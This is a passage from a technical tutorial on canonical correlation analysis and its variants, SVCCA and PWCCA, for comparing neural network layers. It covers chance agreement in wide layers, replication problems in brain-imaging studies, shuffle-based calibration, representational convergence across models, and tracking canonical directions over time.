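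Subspaces of p and q dimensions inside a space of n dimensions must overlap in at least p + q − n dimensions, and Bykhovskaya and Gorin note that this many canonical correlations equal 1 whatever the data. Centring removes one dimension, so ρ1 must be 1 as soon as p + q reaches n. For two layers of 4,096 units, ρ1 is therefore 1 in any comparison on 8,192 inputs or fewer. The limit formula also reaches 1 when c reaches one half.

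At that point ρ1 carries no information. The later correlations may still carry some, but not once a single layer has as many units as there are inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues prove that every measure invariant to invertible linear maps, including CCA, gives the same score to all representations whose rank equals the number of inputs (Theorem 1).

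The proof is short. Let X and Y be two representations with n inputs and p units, where p is at least n, and suppose that in each matrix no row is a weighted sum of the other rows. If p is greater than n, add p − n further rows to each matrix, chosen perpendicular to the existing ones. Both matrices are now square and invertible. An invertible linear map can carry any complete set of independent vectors to any other, so there is an invertible matrix A that turns the enlarged X into the enlarged Y. The same A turns the original rows of X into the original rows of Y, which means that XA = Y. Now compare both with any third representation Z. The measure ignores invertible maps, so XA must get the same score as X, and XA is Y. (Centring leaves only n − 1 independent rows, but the argument works in the same way with those.)

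The proof doesn't require Y to come from a network, so it also holds when Y is a table of random numbers. CCA gives all these representations the highest possible score. A layer that spans the whole space can reproduce every weighted sum of Z's units, so every canonical correlation is 1, and so is their mean.

Wide layers of this kind are common in image networks. A convolutional layer with 64 filters on a 32-by-32 grid has 65,536 units when flattened, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that a similarity measure could need more examples than the network trained on. This objection is weaker for language models, which train on far more text than any comparison would use. Averaging over the grid would reduce the image layer to 64 units, but it would also change what we are comparing, because it discards where in the image each feature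 occurred.

### What happens to a correlation that is real

Chance agreement also distorts the estimate when the layers do share something. Bykhovskaya and Gorin give the result for wide layers that share a single direction with true correlation ρ. For layers of equal width, it simplifies to

estimated ρ1 → (1 − c)ρ + c/ρ

as long as ρ² is greater than c/(1 − c). If ρ² is smaller than this, the estimate settles at the chance value, and ρ1 is the same as it would be if the layers had nothing in common. With 100 units and 1,000 inputs, any true correlation below 0.33 is invisible in this way. With 4,096 units and 10,000 inputs, the threshold is 0.83.

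Suppose we add unrelated units to both layers of the original running example until each has 100, and record 1,000 inputs. The true correlation of 0.894 then comes out as 0.92. If we add units until each layer has 4,096 and record 10,000 inputs, it comes out as 0.986, while layers that share nothing would give 0.984. The shared signal is strong and above the threshold, but it raises ρ1 by only about 0.002, which is too little to be of much use.

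The estimated variates also become less accurate. In the first case, the estimated variate correlates with the true one at 0.99, so we could still work out what the shared signal encodes. In the second, the correlation drops to 0.75, and a large part of the estimated shared signal is noise.

One can also solve the formula for the true correlation ρ. With 100 units and 1,000 inputs, for example, a ρ1 of 0.70 gives a ρ of 0.59. Bykhovskaya and Gorin recommend this when the largest correlation is clearly separated from the rest. It assumes that the layers share only one or a few directions, which may be reasonable for brain scans and questionnaires but is doubtful for two networks trained on the same task.

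### Evidence from brain imaging

The best-documented cases come from studies that relate brain scans to symptoms or behaviour, where each input is a person and researchers cannot easily collect more. In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues reported four biological subtypes of depression. They used CCA to relate connectivity between brain regions to symptoms in 220 patients, then grouped the patients by their values on the first two canonical variates for connectivity.

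Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure on 187 people with depression or anxiety. From 37,675 measures of connectivity, they kept the 150 that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms, then ran CCA between those measures and the symptoms. Like the original study, they found "extremely high" canonical correlations, but neither the correlations nor the clusters were statistically significant. This can happen because, by the formula for unequal widths, ρ1 is about 0.99 for 187 people with 150 variables on one side and 17 on the other, even when the two sides are unrelated.

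The true chance value is even higher, because the formula does not account for how the 150 measures were chosen. Picking the best of 37,675 creates some chance agreement in the data before CCA is run. The original study's significance test did not account for this step either. The same problem arises when someone selects the units of a network by their correlation with another network and then runs CCA on the selected units. Dinga and colleagues' result does not rule out the subtypes, because their sample differed from the original one and included many patients who had only mild symptoms or none at the time of the scan. But the result shows that a very high canonical correlation was not evidence for the subtypes.

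Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, collected 100 canonical correlation analyses from 31 publications on brain and behaviour. For each analysis, they recorded the number of people, the total number of variables in the two datasets, and the reported correlation. Most of the analyses had fewer than ten people per variable. That ratio alone predicted the reported correlations with an R² of 0.83, even though the studies used many kinds of data.

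A reader who knew only the sample sizes could have guessed most of the published correlations fairly well, so the published values added little information. Some of the reported associations may still be real, because if the true correlations were similar across studies, the ratio would account for most of the remaining variation anyway. Helmer and colleagues found most of the results compatible with true correlations from 0 to about 0.5, and they note that researchers may have tried several analyses and published the one with the highest correlation.

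They also calculated that, if the true correlation is 0.3, keeping the errors in the correlation, weights, variates and loadings below 10% takes about 50 people per variable. The formula above fits this well. With 50 people per variable, c = 0.01 on each side, and a true correlation of 0.3 comes out as 0.33, which is 10% too high. A typical study in this field has about five people per variable, the same ratio as 1,000 inputs with 100 units on each side.

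Helmer and colleagues showed the difference in two large datasets by reducing each side to 100 principal components and comparing subsamples of different sizes. In the UK Biobank, with 20,000 people, the correlation settled at about 0.5, well above the chance value of 0.14, and separate halves of the data gave nearly the same weights. In the Human Connectome Project, with 948 people, the chance value is 0.61. The estimated correlation was still falling at the largest available sample size, and the weights from separate subsamples had little in common. A significance test based on shuffled data still found a real association in both datasets, so such a test can correctly detect that two sets of measurements are related even when the estimated directions are mostly noise.

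### Constant and duplicated units

CCA can also fail, no matter how many inputs are used, when some units carry no information of their own. Rectified linear units output zero whenever their total input is negative, and some may output zero on every input in the sample. Other units may saturate, staying at their maximum value on every input. In both cases the unit is constant, so its variance is zero. Two units may also be exact copies, or one may be a weighted sum of several others. In any of these cases, the layer's covariance matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse, and whitening would require dividing by a standard deviation of zero.

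In exact arithmetic, a constant or redundant unit adds nothing to the subspace that the layer spans, so we can drop it without changing any canonical correlation. The p in the chance formula should then be the number of independent directions that remain, not the number of units.

Computers round numbers, however, so a direction that should have zero variance may end up with a tiny positive variance from rounding errors. Whitening scales those errors up to variance 1, and CCA then treats them like any other signal. Kornblith and colleagues note more generally that CCA is sensitive to small disturbances when a matrix has a large condition number, which is the ratio of its largest spread in any direction to its smallest. Near-copies cause the same problem. If two units output s and s + 0.01d, as in the earlier example, the difference between them counts as a full direction even if d is only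 noise.

The result in these cases depends on the implementation. A program that inverts the covariance matrix directly may stop with an error or return meaningless values. Another may discard the empty directions but still count each as a canonical correlation of zero, which lowers the mean. If the program doesn't centre the data, a constant unit in one layer is proportional to a constant unit in the other, so ρ1 is 1.

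In simulations for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) computed the mean canonical correlation for pairs of independent random matrices with more and more columns. The mean rose until the number of columns, p, reached the number of inputs, n, and then fell in proportion to n/p. By Kornblith and colleagues' theorem, it should have stayed at 1. The fall is what one would expect if the code added up n correlations of 1 and divided by p, which counts the missing directions as zeros. Two very wide layers could therefore get a mean near 1 or near 0, depending on whether the code divides by n or p. It is safer to check the variances of each layer's principal components first, remove the directions whose variance is zero up to rounding error, and report how many remain.

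### Correcting for chance

The most direct remedy is to use more inputs. This is easier with networks than with patients, since running another million sentences through a model takes few resources. Storing the activations takes more, and the new inputs help fully only if they are independent of the old ones.

To compute a held-out correlation, one finds the canonical directions on one part of the inputs and correlates the resulting weighted sums on the rest. If the layers share nothing, the directions fit coincidences that do not recur, so the held-out correlation averages zero. With 500 held-out inputs, it would typically be within about 0.05 of zero.

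The split leaves less data for the fit. With 100 units, fitting on 500 inputs instead of 1,000 raises the weakest true correlation CCA can detect from 0.33 to 0.50. When the layers do share something, the held-out value is also too low, because the estimated directions are partly wrong. In Helmer and colleagues' simulations, it was about as far below the true correlation as the ordinary estimate was above it, so the two values roughly bracket the true one. The held-out inputs must also resemble those used for the fit, since a change in the data can be enough to make a frozen fit fail.

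If we keep only the 20 highest-variance principal components of each layer before running CCA, the chance value on 1,000 inputs drops from 0.60 to 0.28. Choosing components by variance does not introduce the bias that affected the depression studies, because we choose each layer's components without using the other layer. SVCCA includes this step.

Keeping fewer components may also discard what the layers share. In the running example, keeping one component per layer would leave only the unrelated units 10a and 10b and remove the shared signal. Helmer and colleagues describe the same trade-off and advise against any fixed number of components. In the UK Biobank data, the correlation rose until they kept about 10 behavioural components and 20 to 40 brain components, and then levelled off. In the smaller dataset, replacing 100 components on each side with 68 for the brain and 32 for behaviour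 made the weights more stable and raised the held-out correlation.

**Ridge regularisation.** Instead of removing low-variance directions, we can penalise them. The canonical ridge adds a constant κ (kappa) to the variance of every unit in the denominator of the formula for ρ1:

uᵀCxy v / √((uᵀCxx u + κuᵀu)(vᵀCyy v + κvᵀv))

The terms κuᵀu and κvᵀv penalise the large weights that a direction with little variance needs to reach a variance of 1. The penalty also makes the covariance matrices invertible, even when some units are constant or duplicated.

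But the result is no longer a correlation. In the running example, unlimited inputs leave no chance agreement to correct, yet a κ of 0.1 still lowers ρ1 from 0.894 to 0.82, and a κ of 1 lowers it to 0.47. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the values become arbitrarily small as κ grows, so one has to rescale them before comparing them. They considered the method less useful for exploratory work. Choosing κ by testing many values on held-out data takes a lot of computation, and they argue that regularisation makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. The penalty also makes the result depend on each unit's scale, so it is no longer invariant to linear mixing. Some researchers may welcome that, but they would no longer be measuring what CCA measures.

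Shuffling the rows of the second layer's matrix and leaving the first layer's matrix unchanged pairs the activations for one image with those for another. This destroys every real link between the layers but preserves their widths, variances and internal correlations. Running CCA on the shuffled data therefore gives a value of ρ1 that is due to chance alone, and repeating the shuffle a few hundred times gives the distribution of such values. The method requires no formula and works for any similarity measure.

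Gröger and colleagues use the shuffled scores to calibrate the observed score. They shuffle at least 200 times, pool the results with the observed score, and set a threshold τ that only the top 5% exceed. A score at or below τ becomes 0. For measures with a maximum of 1, a score s above τ becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), so a perfect score stays at 1. In their simulations with unrelated data, raw scores rose with width for most measures, while calibrated scores stayed at zero.

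A calibrated score measures how far a result exceeds chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess, 1 − τ. It does not estimate the true correlation. For 100 units and 1,000 inputs, τ for ρ1 is about 0.61. An observed ρ1 of 0.70 then has a calibrated score of (0.70 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.23, whereas solving the formula for a single shared direction gave a true correlation of 0.59.

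Calibration against shuffled pairings fails when the two layers together have at least as many units as there are inputs. Every shuffle then gives a ρ1 of 1, as does the real pairing, so the real score cannot exceed the threshold. Calibration also doesn't control for obvious properties of the inputs. Two image networks that share only a sensitivity to brightness would score well above the shuffled pairings, because shuffling also breaks the link through brightness.

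The shuffle test also assumes that the rows are interchangeable. If several rows come from the same document, Gröger and colleagues recommend a restricted shuffle that preserves the grouping, for instance by moving whole blocks of rows. The test is slower for CCA than for many other measures because it repeats a matrix decomposition at every shuffle.

### Do models converge as they improve?

Gröger and colleagues developed their method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network processes images and the other processes text. As evidence, Huh and colleagues showed that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the models' ability. But more capable models are usually wider and deeper, and greater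 width and depth can each raise a score by chance.

Width raises it as described above. Depth raises it because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 144. Calibrating each pair of layers separately doesn't fix this, because the maximum still comes from a larger pool. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle to all the layers of one model, take the maximum over all pairs, and repeat. They then compare the observed maximum with the distribution of shuffled maxima. In simulations with unrelated layers, the raw maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2, but the calibrated maximum did not change with depth.

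They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 1,024 pairs of images and texts, using 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. For many of these pairings, ρ1 would have equalled 1 whatever the models had learned.

The main test was how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's ability. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities between inputs, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes similarity, which measures how well one representation fits another after a rotation. SVCCA scores also stopped rising with ability. Calibration hardly changed the results for measures of local structure. One of these, mutual nearest neighbours, counts how many of each input's ten closest neighbours are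 the same in both models. Its correlation with ability was 0.85 before calibration and 0.84 after. Chance has little influence on this measure because two unrelated models of any width would share only about 1% of neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

After calibration, all 204 pairings still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, but the evidence that overall similarity increases with ability largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore suggest the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, a narrower claim that models converge on which inputs are neighbours. They found no such agreement on how far apart close neighbours are. A comparison of video models with language models gave the same general pattern.

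The evidence against overall convergence is weaker than the evidence for local convergence. A correlation of 0.45 is still a positive trend. Wide models also have high thresholds, which leave little room above chance, so a real increase in similarity among the largest models could be hard to see with only 1,024 inputs. Repeating the test with several hundred thousand inputs would lower the thresholds and help show whether overall convergence occurs.

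## What do SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA change?

The mean canonical correlation counts every direction equally, so a direction with a millionth of a layer's variance affects the score as much as the one with the most variance. If most directions in a wide layer have very low variance, the mean mainly reflects noise. Two variants of CCA designed for neural networks are meant to fix this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) removes the low-variance directions before running CCA. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but gives the low-variance ones less weight in the average.

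### The SVCCA algorithm

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced the first of these variants because they considered many low-variance directions in networks to be mainly noise. The method has four steps:

1. Centre each representation and use the singular value decomposition to find its principal components.
2. In each layer separately, keep the smallest number of top components that together hold 99% of the variance.
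3. Run CCA on the two reduced representations.
4. Average the canonical correlations over the smaller of the two retained sets.

In the running example, 10a accounts for 99.01% (100/101) of the first layer's variance, so a 99% threshold keeps 10a and drops s. In the second layer, 10b accounts for only 98.77%, so the same threshold keeps both units. CCA then compares 10a with (10b, s + e), which are uncorrelated, and SVCCA returns 0. With a threshold of 99.1%, both layers keep both units and SVCCA returns 0.447, the same as the plain mean.

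SVCCA's truncation removes constant and duplicated units, lowers the chance correlation, and makes the average more meaningful when the unshared directions have low variance. Suppose two layers of 200 units share 50 directions perfectly, and the other 150 in each layer are weak noise. The plain mean correlation is 0.25, but SVCCA drops the noise and returns 1. If the other 150 directions have high variance, SVCCA keeps them and its score stays at 0.25.

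Raghu and colleagues give a similar example, comparing a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional ones. Both larger layers contain the smaller one, but the remaining 150 directions are noise in one and useful signals in the other. Raghu and colleagues argue that the first step of SVCCA distinguishes the two cases, though it does so only through the number of directions it keeps. The averaged score is 1 in both cases, because the smaller layer has only 50 directions and all of them have a perfect match.

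Flattened convolutional layers need an extra step because they have so many units. Raghu and colleagues apply a Fourier transform to each filter's output, which rewrites the grid of values as a sum of waves. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image, and the convolutions wrap around at the edges, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix for 64 filters on a 32-by-32 grid then splits into 1,024 blocks of 64 by 64, which a program can handle one at a time. The transform acts as a rotation, so it doesn't change the canonical correlations. Real datasets don't contain every shifted copy, but Raghu and colleagues found that the covariances between frequencies were still close to zero in an ImageNet network.

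A simpler option for comparing the same layer in two networks is to treat each grid position as a separate row. A layer with 64 channels and 1,024 grid positions then has 64 units and 1,024 rows per image. These rows are not independent inputs, because neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the image.

### The invariance that truncation gives up

CCA gives the same result under any invertible linear mixing of a layer's units. SVCCA does so only if the mixing leaves the retained subspace unchanged, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. Rotating a layer or multiplying all its units by the same number doesn't change which components hold the most variance, so SVCCA is invariant to both operations, but other linear maps can change its score.

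The mixed layer (10a, 10a + s) has the same canonical correlations with the second layer as the original layer (10a, s). Its first principal component is almost entirely 10a and holds 99.75% of the variance. At a threshold of 99.5%, SVCCA therefore keeps one direction of the mixed layer but both directions of the original. The mixed layer's SVCCA score with the second layer is 0.045, while the original's is 0.447, although the mixed and original layers carry the same information.

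Rescaling single units can also change the result. Some researchers standardise each unit to variance 1 before comparing layers. In the running example, this would give s half of the first layer's variance, and SVCCA at 99% would return 0.447 instead of 0.

The effect also appears in trained networks. Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each unit separately, so CCA would give a similarity of exactly 1 between a layer and its normalised version. Raghu and colleagues found SVCCA scores slightly below 1 for such pairs because, they explain, normalisation changes which directions make up the top 99% of the variance. The drop would be larger in a layer where a few units had much higher variance than the rest.

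### Choosing a threshold

Klabunde and colleagues describe keeping 99% of the variance as the usual choice, but the SVCCA paper defines the threshold in two ways. Its main text refers to variance, while the formula in its appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. A component's variance is proportional to the square of its singular value, so the appendix formula gives low-variance directions more weight and keeps more of them. In the running example, the first layer's singular values are in the ratio 10 to 1. The loud unit accounts for only 91% of their sum, which is below the 99% threshold, so both units are kept and the score is 0.447.

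The two rules can differ widely in larger layers. Suppose a layer has 100 principal components with standard deviations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100. The variance rule keeps 38 of them and the appendix rule keeps 95. Two studies that both report "SVCCA at 99%" may therefore have discarded very different numbers of components.

A sharp cut-off also makes the score unstable when a component lies close to it. With 1,000 inputs and Gaussian signals, sampling error would push the loud unit's share of the first layer's variance below 99% in about 44% of samples. SVCCA would be near 0.45 in those samples and near zero in the others, even though neither network had changed.

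No threshold works for every purpose. Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity scores can match the corresponding layers of separately trained networks, and SVCCA failed at all of the several thresholds they tried. It seems best to compute the score over a range of thresholds, perhaps from 95% to 99.9%, and to report how many directions each layer keeps. If the score hardly changes over that range, the choice of threshold doesn't matter much. If it climbs steeply near the top of the range, as in the running example, the shared structure is in the faint directions, which is itself worth reporting.

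Whitening each layer only partly also avoids the cut-off. Klabunde and colleagues describe a measure by Williams and colleagues that multiplies each centred layer by αI + (1 − α)C^(−1/2), where C is proportional to the layer's covariance matrix and α runs from 0 to 1. It then finds the rotation that best aligns the two results and reports the remaining angle between them. At α = 0 the layers are fully whitened, as in CCA, and at α = 1 they keep their original scale. In the running example, the cosine of that angle falls from 0.447 at α = 0 to 0.20 at 0.1, 0.03 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 1. The user still has to choose α, but a small change in it has only a small effect.

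A more direct test of whether low-variance directions matter is to delete them from the network and see whether its accuracy falls. Raghu and colleagues ran a closely related experiment.

### How many directions does a layer need?

"SVCCA: Singular Vector Canonical Correlation Analysis for Deep Learning Dynamics and Interpretability" compares the same layer in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. It then projects the layer's output onto the top k SVCCA directions, discarding the rest, and measures accuracy without retraining. For a fully connected layer of 512 units, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Matching that accuracy with individual units took far more than 25 of them, whether they were chosen at random or for their high activations.

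The important directions were also spread over many units. When Raghu and colleagues restricted the top 20 directions to the 100 most relevant units, accuracy was lower than with the unrestricted directions. They concluded that each direction involves at least five units on average.

Because this experiment changes the activations, it provides evidence that the network uses the directions it shares with another network. CCA's contribution to the result is less clear, because Raghu and colleagues compared SVCCA directions with individual units but not with the top principal components, which might have done nearly as well. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, and the network's ten output scores are weighted sums of its last hidden layer, so ten well-chosen directions in that layer would reproduce them exactly. It is therefore not so surprising that a later layer needs only 25 directions, and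 a task with thousands of possible outputs could require many more.

A second test in the same paper suggests that comparing a layer with its own network's output scores is a better way to choose directions for compression than comparing it with another network. Using this method, Raghu and colleagues shrank each of the last five layers to 35% of its original size with little loss of accuracy.

### Do layers settle from the input upward?

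The best-known finding of the 2017 paper is that layers near the input reached their final form first and later layers followed. Raghu and colleagues compared every layer at several points in training with every layer of the finished network. They saw this order in both a plain convolutional network and a residual network, except at the very top, and a similar pattern in a recurrent language model.

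This suggested a way to save computation, called Freeze Training. It stops updating each layer after a share of the training time equal to the layer's position divided by the number of layers. In a ten-layer network, the third layer would freeze after 30% of training. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the computation needed for training and slightly improved accuracy on new images.

Later studies mostly confirm that earlier layers settle first, but they disagree about how much of a network settles early. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) used linear CKA to compare checkpoints of the Pythia language models with their final versions. Earlier layers converged faster at every size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But in the largest model, nearly all layers resembled their final state within the first 20% of training. At that point, the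 largest model's average similarity to its final state was 0.8 for one of the two main components of each layer and 0.7 for the other, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) used a different measure on Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, building a dictionary to describe each checkpoint's activations and then comparing the dictionaries. Only the first two layers stabilised before training ended, and not until its last third. Whether a layer has "settled" therefore depends a good deal on the measure and on how close to its final state the layer has to be. *Layer by Layer* (2025), which tracked several properties of Pythia's representations during training, also found that the earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase. The middle layers changed most, so layers don't simply settle in order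 from bottom to top.

Researchers have not agreed on why shallow layers converge early. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes it to flatter minima, which make these layers' gradients more stable. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) notes that some proposed explanations contradict each other. Shallow layers may stop changing because they have reached a good solution, or because their gradients have become too small to change them. Part of the pattern probably follows from the architecture. Each layer computes its output from the one below, so its output will usually keep changing as long as the lower layer's does.

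The layers may also learn in the same bursts, even if the lower ones settle sooner. *LCA* (2019) measured how much each layer contributed to reducing the training error at each step. In a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, 12 of the 20 moments of peak learning coincided across all layers, far more than chance would produce.

*Backward Feature Correction* (2020) found that training layers one after another gave much worse accuracy than training them together. In two common types of image network, accuracy stopped improving after the third layer. The paper attributes this to lower layers fitting overly complex patterns when trained alone, which the higher layers would otherwise correct. This is compatible with Freeze Training, which trains the lower layers alongside the higher ones before freezing them, but it is a reason not to freeze them too soon.

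### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos and colleagues proposed PWCCA a year after SVCCA, having found that many canonical directions were still changing after a network's performance had levelled off. They inferred that these directions were noise and that the plain mean would underestimate similarity. One option was Bartlett's test, which estimates how many of the correlations are statistically significant, but they considered it too expensive to compute. They chose a weighted mean instead, in which a canonical variate counts for more if it accounts for more of the layer's activity:

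α_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, x_j⟩|

PWCCA = Σ_i α_i ρ_i / Σ_i α_i

Here x_j is the column of activations of unit j in one of the layers, the reference layer. h_i is the i-th canonical variate of that layer, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h_i, x_j⟩ is the sum of their products over all inputs. The weight α_i is therefore proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the variate's covariances with the units. Morcos and colleagues call 1 − PWCCA the CCA distance.

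With the first layer of the running example as the reference, s has a covariance of 1 with its own unit, and a has a covariance of 10 with its own. The shared pair therefore has a weight of 1/11, and PWCCA is 0.894/11, or about 0.08. This value is small, but it still reflects the shared signal, which SVCCA at 99% misses. If we swap the scales, so that the layers become (a, 10s) and (b, 10(s + e)), the shared signal has the larger scale, but every canonical correlation stays the same.

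| Measure | Shared signal quiet | Shared signal loud |
|---|---|---|
| First canonical correlation | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0 | 0.894 |
| SVCCA, 99.5% of variance | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| SVCCA, 99% of summed singular values | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| PWCCA, first layer as reference | 0.08 | 0.81 |

PWCCA depends on which layer is the reference. In the running example, using the second layer as the reference gives a score of 0.09 instead of 0.08, because the noise e makes that layer's quiet unit slightly louder. The difference is much greater if the shared signal is quiet in one layer and loud in the other. Comparing (10a, s) with (b, 10(s + e)) gives 0.08 with the first as the reference and 0.82 with the second. Both scores are informative, because the shared signal is a small part of one layer and a large part of the other. A single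 PWCCA value is hard to interpret unless the researcher states which layer supplied the weights. Kornblith and colleagues computed the score both ways and added the results.

The choice of reference layer matters even more when the layers differ in width, because CCA gives only as many pairs of canonical variates as the narrower layer has units. If the second layer had only the unit s + e, there would be one pair, which would get all the weight, and PWCCA would be 0.894 even with (10a, s) as the reference. The score would leave out 10a, which makes up 99% of the reference layer's variance. Using the narrower layer as the reference avoids this, because its variates account for all of its activity, but the score then doesn't measure how much of the wider layer is unshared.

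PWCCA weights a signal by the sum of its absolute covariances with the reference layer's units, so a signal also counts for more when it is spread over many units. A signal with variance 1 in a single unit has a weight of 1. If it is spread evenly over 100 units with the same total variance, its covariance with each unit is 0.1 and its weight is 10. Even a rotation of the reference layer can therefore change the PWCCA result, although no invertible mixing of the other layer does.

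Squaring the covariances would remove this dependence on how the signal is spread. Kornblith and colleagues prove that squaring both the covariances and the canonical correlations, with the narrower layer as the reference, gives the R² from predicting that layer by linear regression on the other. In the running example, this R² is 0.8%, the same value that the covariance version of the redundancy index gave. It is easier to interpret than PWCCA, so it may be preferable for many purposes.

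PWCCA does not correct for chance agreement either. If two layers are unrelated, the variates that CCA finds are random combinations of the whitened units, so the weights are unrelated to the sizes of the correlations. On average, PWCCA equals the plain mean of the correlations. For Gaussian activations, this is about 0.27 with 100 units and 1,000 inputs, and about 0.57 with 4,096 units and 10,000 inputs. SVCCA lowers these values if its threshold removes many directions. Some researchers, including Morcos and colleagues in part of their work, combine truncation with weighting.

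### Signal and noise in a synthetic test

To test the weighting, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers with 200 units and 2,000 inputs. In the first layer, between 20 and 199 units carried signals, and the rest carried much weaker noise. The second layer contained a rotated copy of the signals and new noise. As the number of signal units fell, the plain mean dropped sharply, although the signals still matched perfectly. PWCCA was much less affected, and SVCCA was in between.

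PWCCA works only if the shared signals have more variance than the unshared noise, and the test assumes that they do. Morcos and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that removing a network's small weights usually does little harm. That is reasonable evidence that low-variance activity is often unimportant, but it doesn't show that high-variance activity is shared. In the running example, the high-variance units are the unshared ones, and PWCCA gives a much lower score than the plain mean.

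### What PWCCA showed about trained networks

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA for the comparison described earlier between networks trained on correct labels and networks trained on shuffled labels. The second group all had the same shuffled labels, so in principle they could have found a common solution. Yet in the later layers they were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on correct labels. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar, probably because detecting edges and other simple features is useful whatever the labels are.

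At the output layer, the networks within each group agreed almost perfectly on the training images because every network had learned nearly all of its labels. On test images, only the networks trained on correct labels still agreed with each other.

Plain CCA and SVCCA gave broadly the same results as PWCCA, so the main finding doesn't depend on the weighting. Plain CCA, however, did not show that the networks trained on correct labels became more similar in the last two layers. Morcos and colleagues also write that plain CCA and SVCCA overestimate the distance between early layers, but the true distance is unknown, and this judgement depends on treating PWCCA as the standard.

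They then trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter of the default size to seven times that size. Wider networks were more similar to each other, with the average distance falling from about 0.47 to 0.28. In untrained networks, it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect came from training. All comparisons used 128 filters from the final layer, which kept the chance value the same at every width.

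Across pairs of networks, the CCA distance had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues computed the distance on training data, and they suggest that it could be used to predict how well a network will do on new data without a validation set. The correlation is weaker support for this than it seems, because the networks differed in width. Greater width makes networks both more accurate and more similar, which could produce a strong correlation even if distance had no link with accuracy among networks of the same width.

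In another experiment, they trained 200 networks of the same size with different learning rates and compared them at the eighth layer. The networks fell into five clusters by learning rate, and one cluster was very different from the other four. Yet all the networks had similar training error, and many had similar test accuracy. So two networks of the same width can be about equally accurate and still be far apart in CCA distance.

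## How should the rotation of canonical directions over time be read?

Researchers also use CCA to track change. They may compare two layers at regular points in training, or two models each day as new data arrive. Each comparison gives a first canonical correlation and a first canonical direction for each side, so three quantities can be followed over time:

- ρ1, the strength of the best agreement at each time point
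- Δρ, the change in ρ1 since the previous time point
- θ, the angle between a layer's first canonical direction now and its first canonical direction at the previous time point

*Latent Geometry as a Structural Monitor* (Chhabra, 2026) uses these three quantities to monitor a computer network for disruptions. ρ1 and Δρ are meant to measure how strongly the two sides are correlated, while θ is meant to show whether they are still correlated along the same directions.

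In a variant of the running example, the first layer has a third unit with a new signal r of variance 1, so it outputs (10a, s, r). The second layer outputs (10b, s + e) on Monday and (10b, r + e) on Tuesday. ρ1 is 0.894 on both days, so Δρ is zero. But the first layer's canonical direction turns by 90°, from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1), because the layers now share r instead of s.

The second layer's direction does not turn, because all its weight is on the second unit on both days, even though that unit has switched from s to r. The angle between two weight vectors depends only on which units CCA uses, so it is informative only if the units keep their meaning. This assumption is reasonable when the models are fixed and only the data change, but much less reasonable when a network is still training.

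### Frozen fit or refit?

Measuring the angle by which canonical directions rotate requires a refit, which means running CCA again at each time point. Each refit measures whether the layers share anything at that time. A frozen fit estimates the directions once and then correlates the same two weighted sums on all later data, which measures whether the layers still share what they shared at the start.

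| Second layer on Tuesday | Frozen fit from Monday | Refit on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| (10b, s + e), as on Monday | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| (10b, r + e), a different shared signal | 0 | 0.894 |
| (10b, t), nothing shared | 0 | 0 |

If the correlation along canonical directions fitted at an earlier time falls to zero, the layers may have stopped sharing anything or may have begun to share something else. Refitting CCA at the later time is the only way to tell which.

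The correlation from a frozen fit can also fall when the layers still share the same signal. In the mixed layer (10a, 10a + s), weights of −1 and 1 recover s because the two copies of 10a cancel. If the first unit's output grows by 10%, to 11a, the frozen variate becomes s − a, and its correlation with the second layer drops from 0.894 to 0.63. If the output doubles, the correlation drops to 0.09. A refit gives 0.894 in both cases because the units still span the same subspace.

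New data can have the same effect even if neither model changes. Suppose Monday's estimate for the layer (10a, s) is slightly off, with weights of 0.01 and 1. The variate is then s + 0.1a, which has a correlation of 0.89 with s + e, so the error has little effect. If the standard deviation of a is fifty times larger in Tuesday's inputs, the same weights give a variate dominated by a, and the correlation falls to 0.18. A small error in a frozen fit can therefore sharply lower the correlation on new data when a layer has strong directions that the other layer doesn't share.

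Refits have a different weakness because each one picks up chance agreement in its own batch of data and adds new estimation error to its directions. A frozen fit avoids this on later data because its correlation is computed on data not used for fitting. It seems best to report both the refit and frozen correlations.

### Why can the angle be large when nothing has changed?

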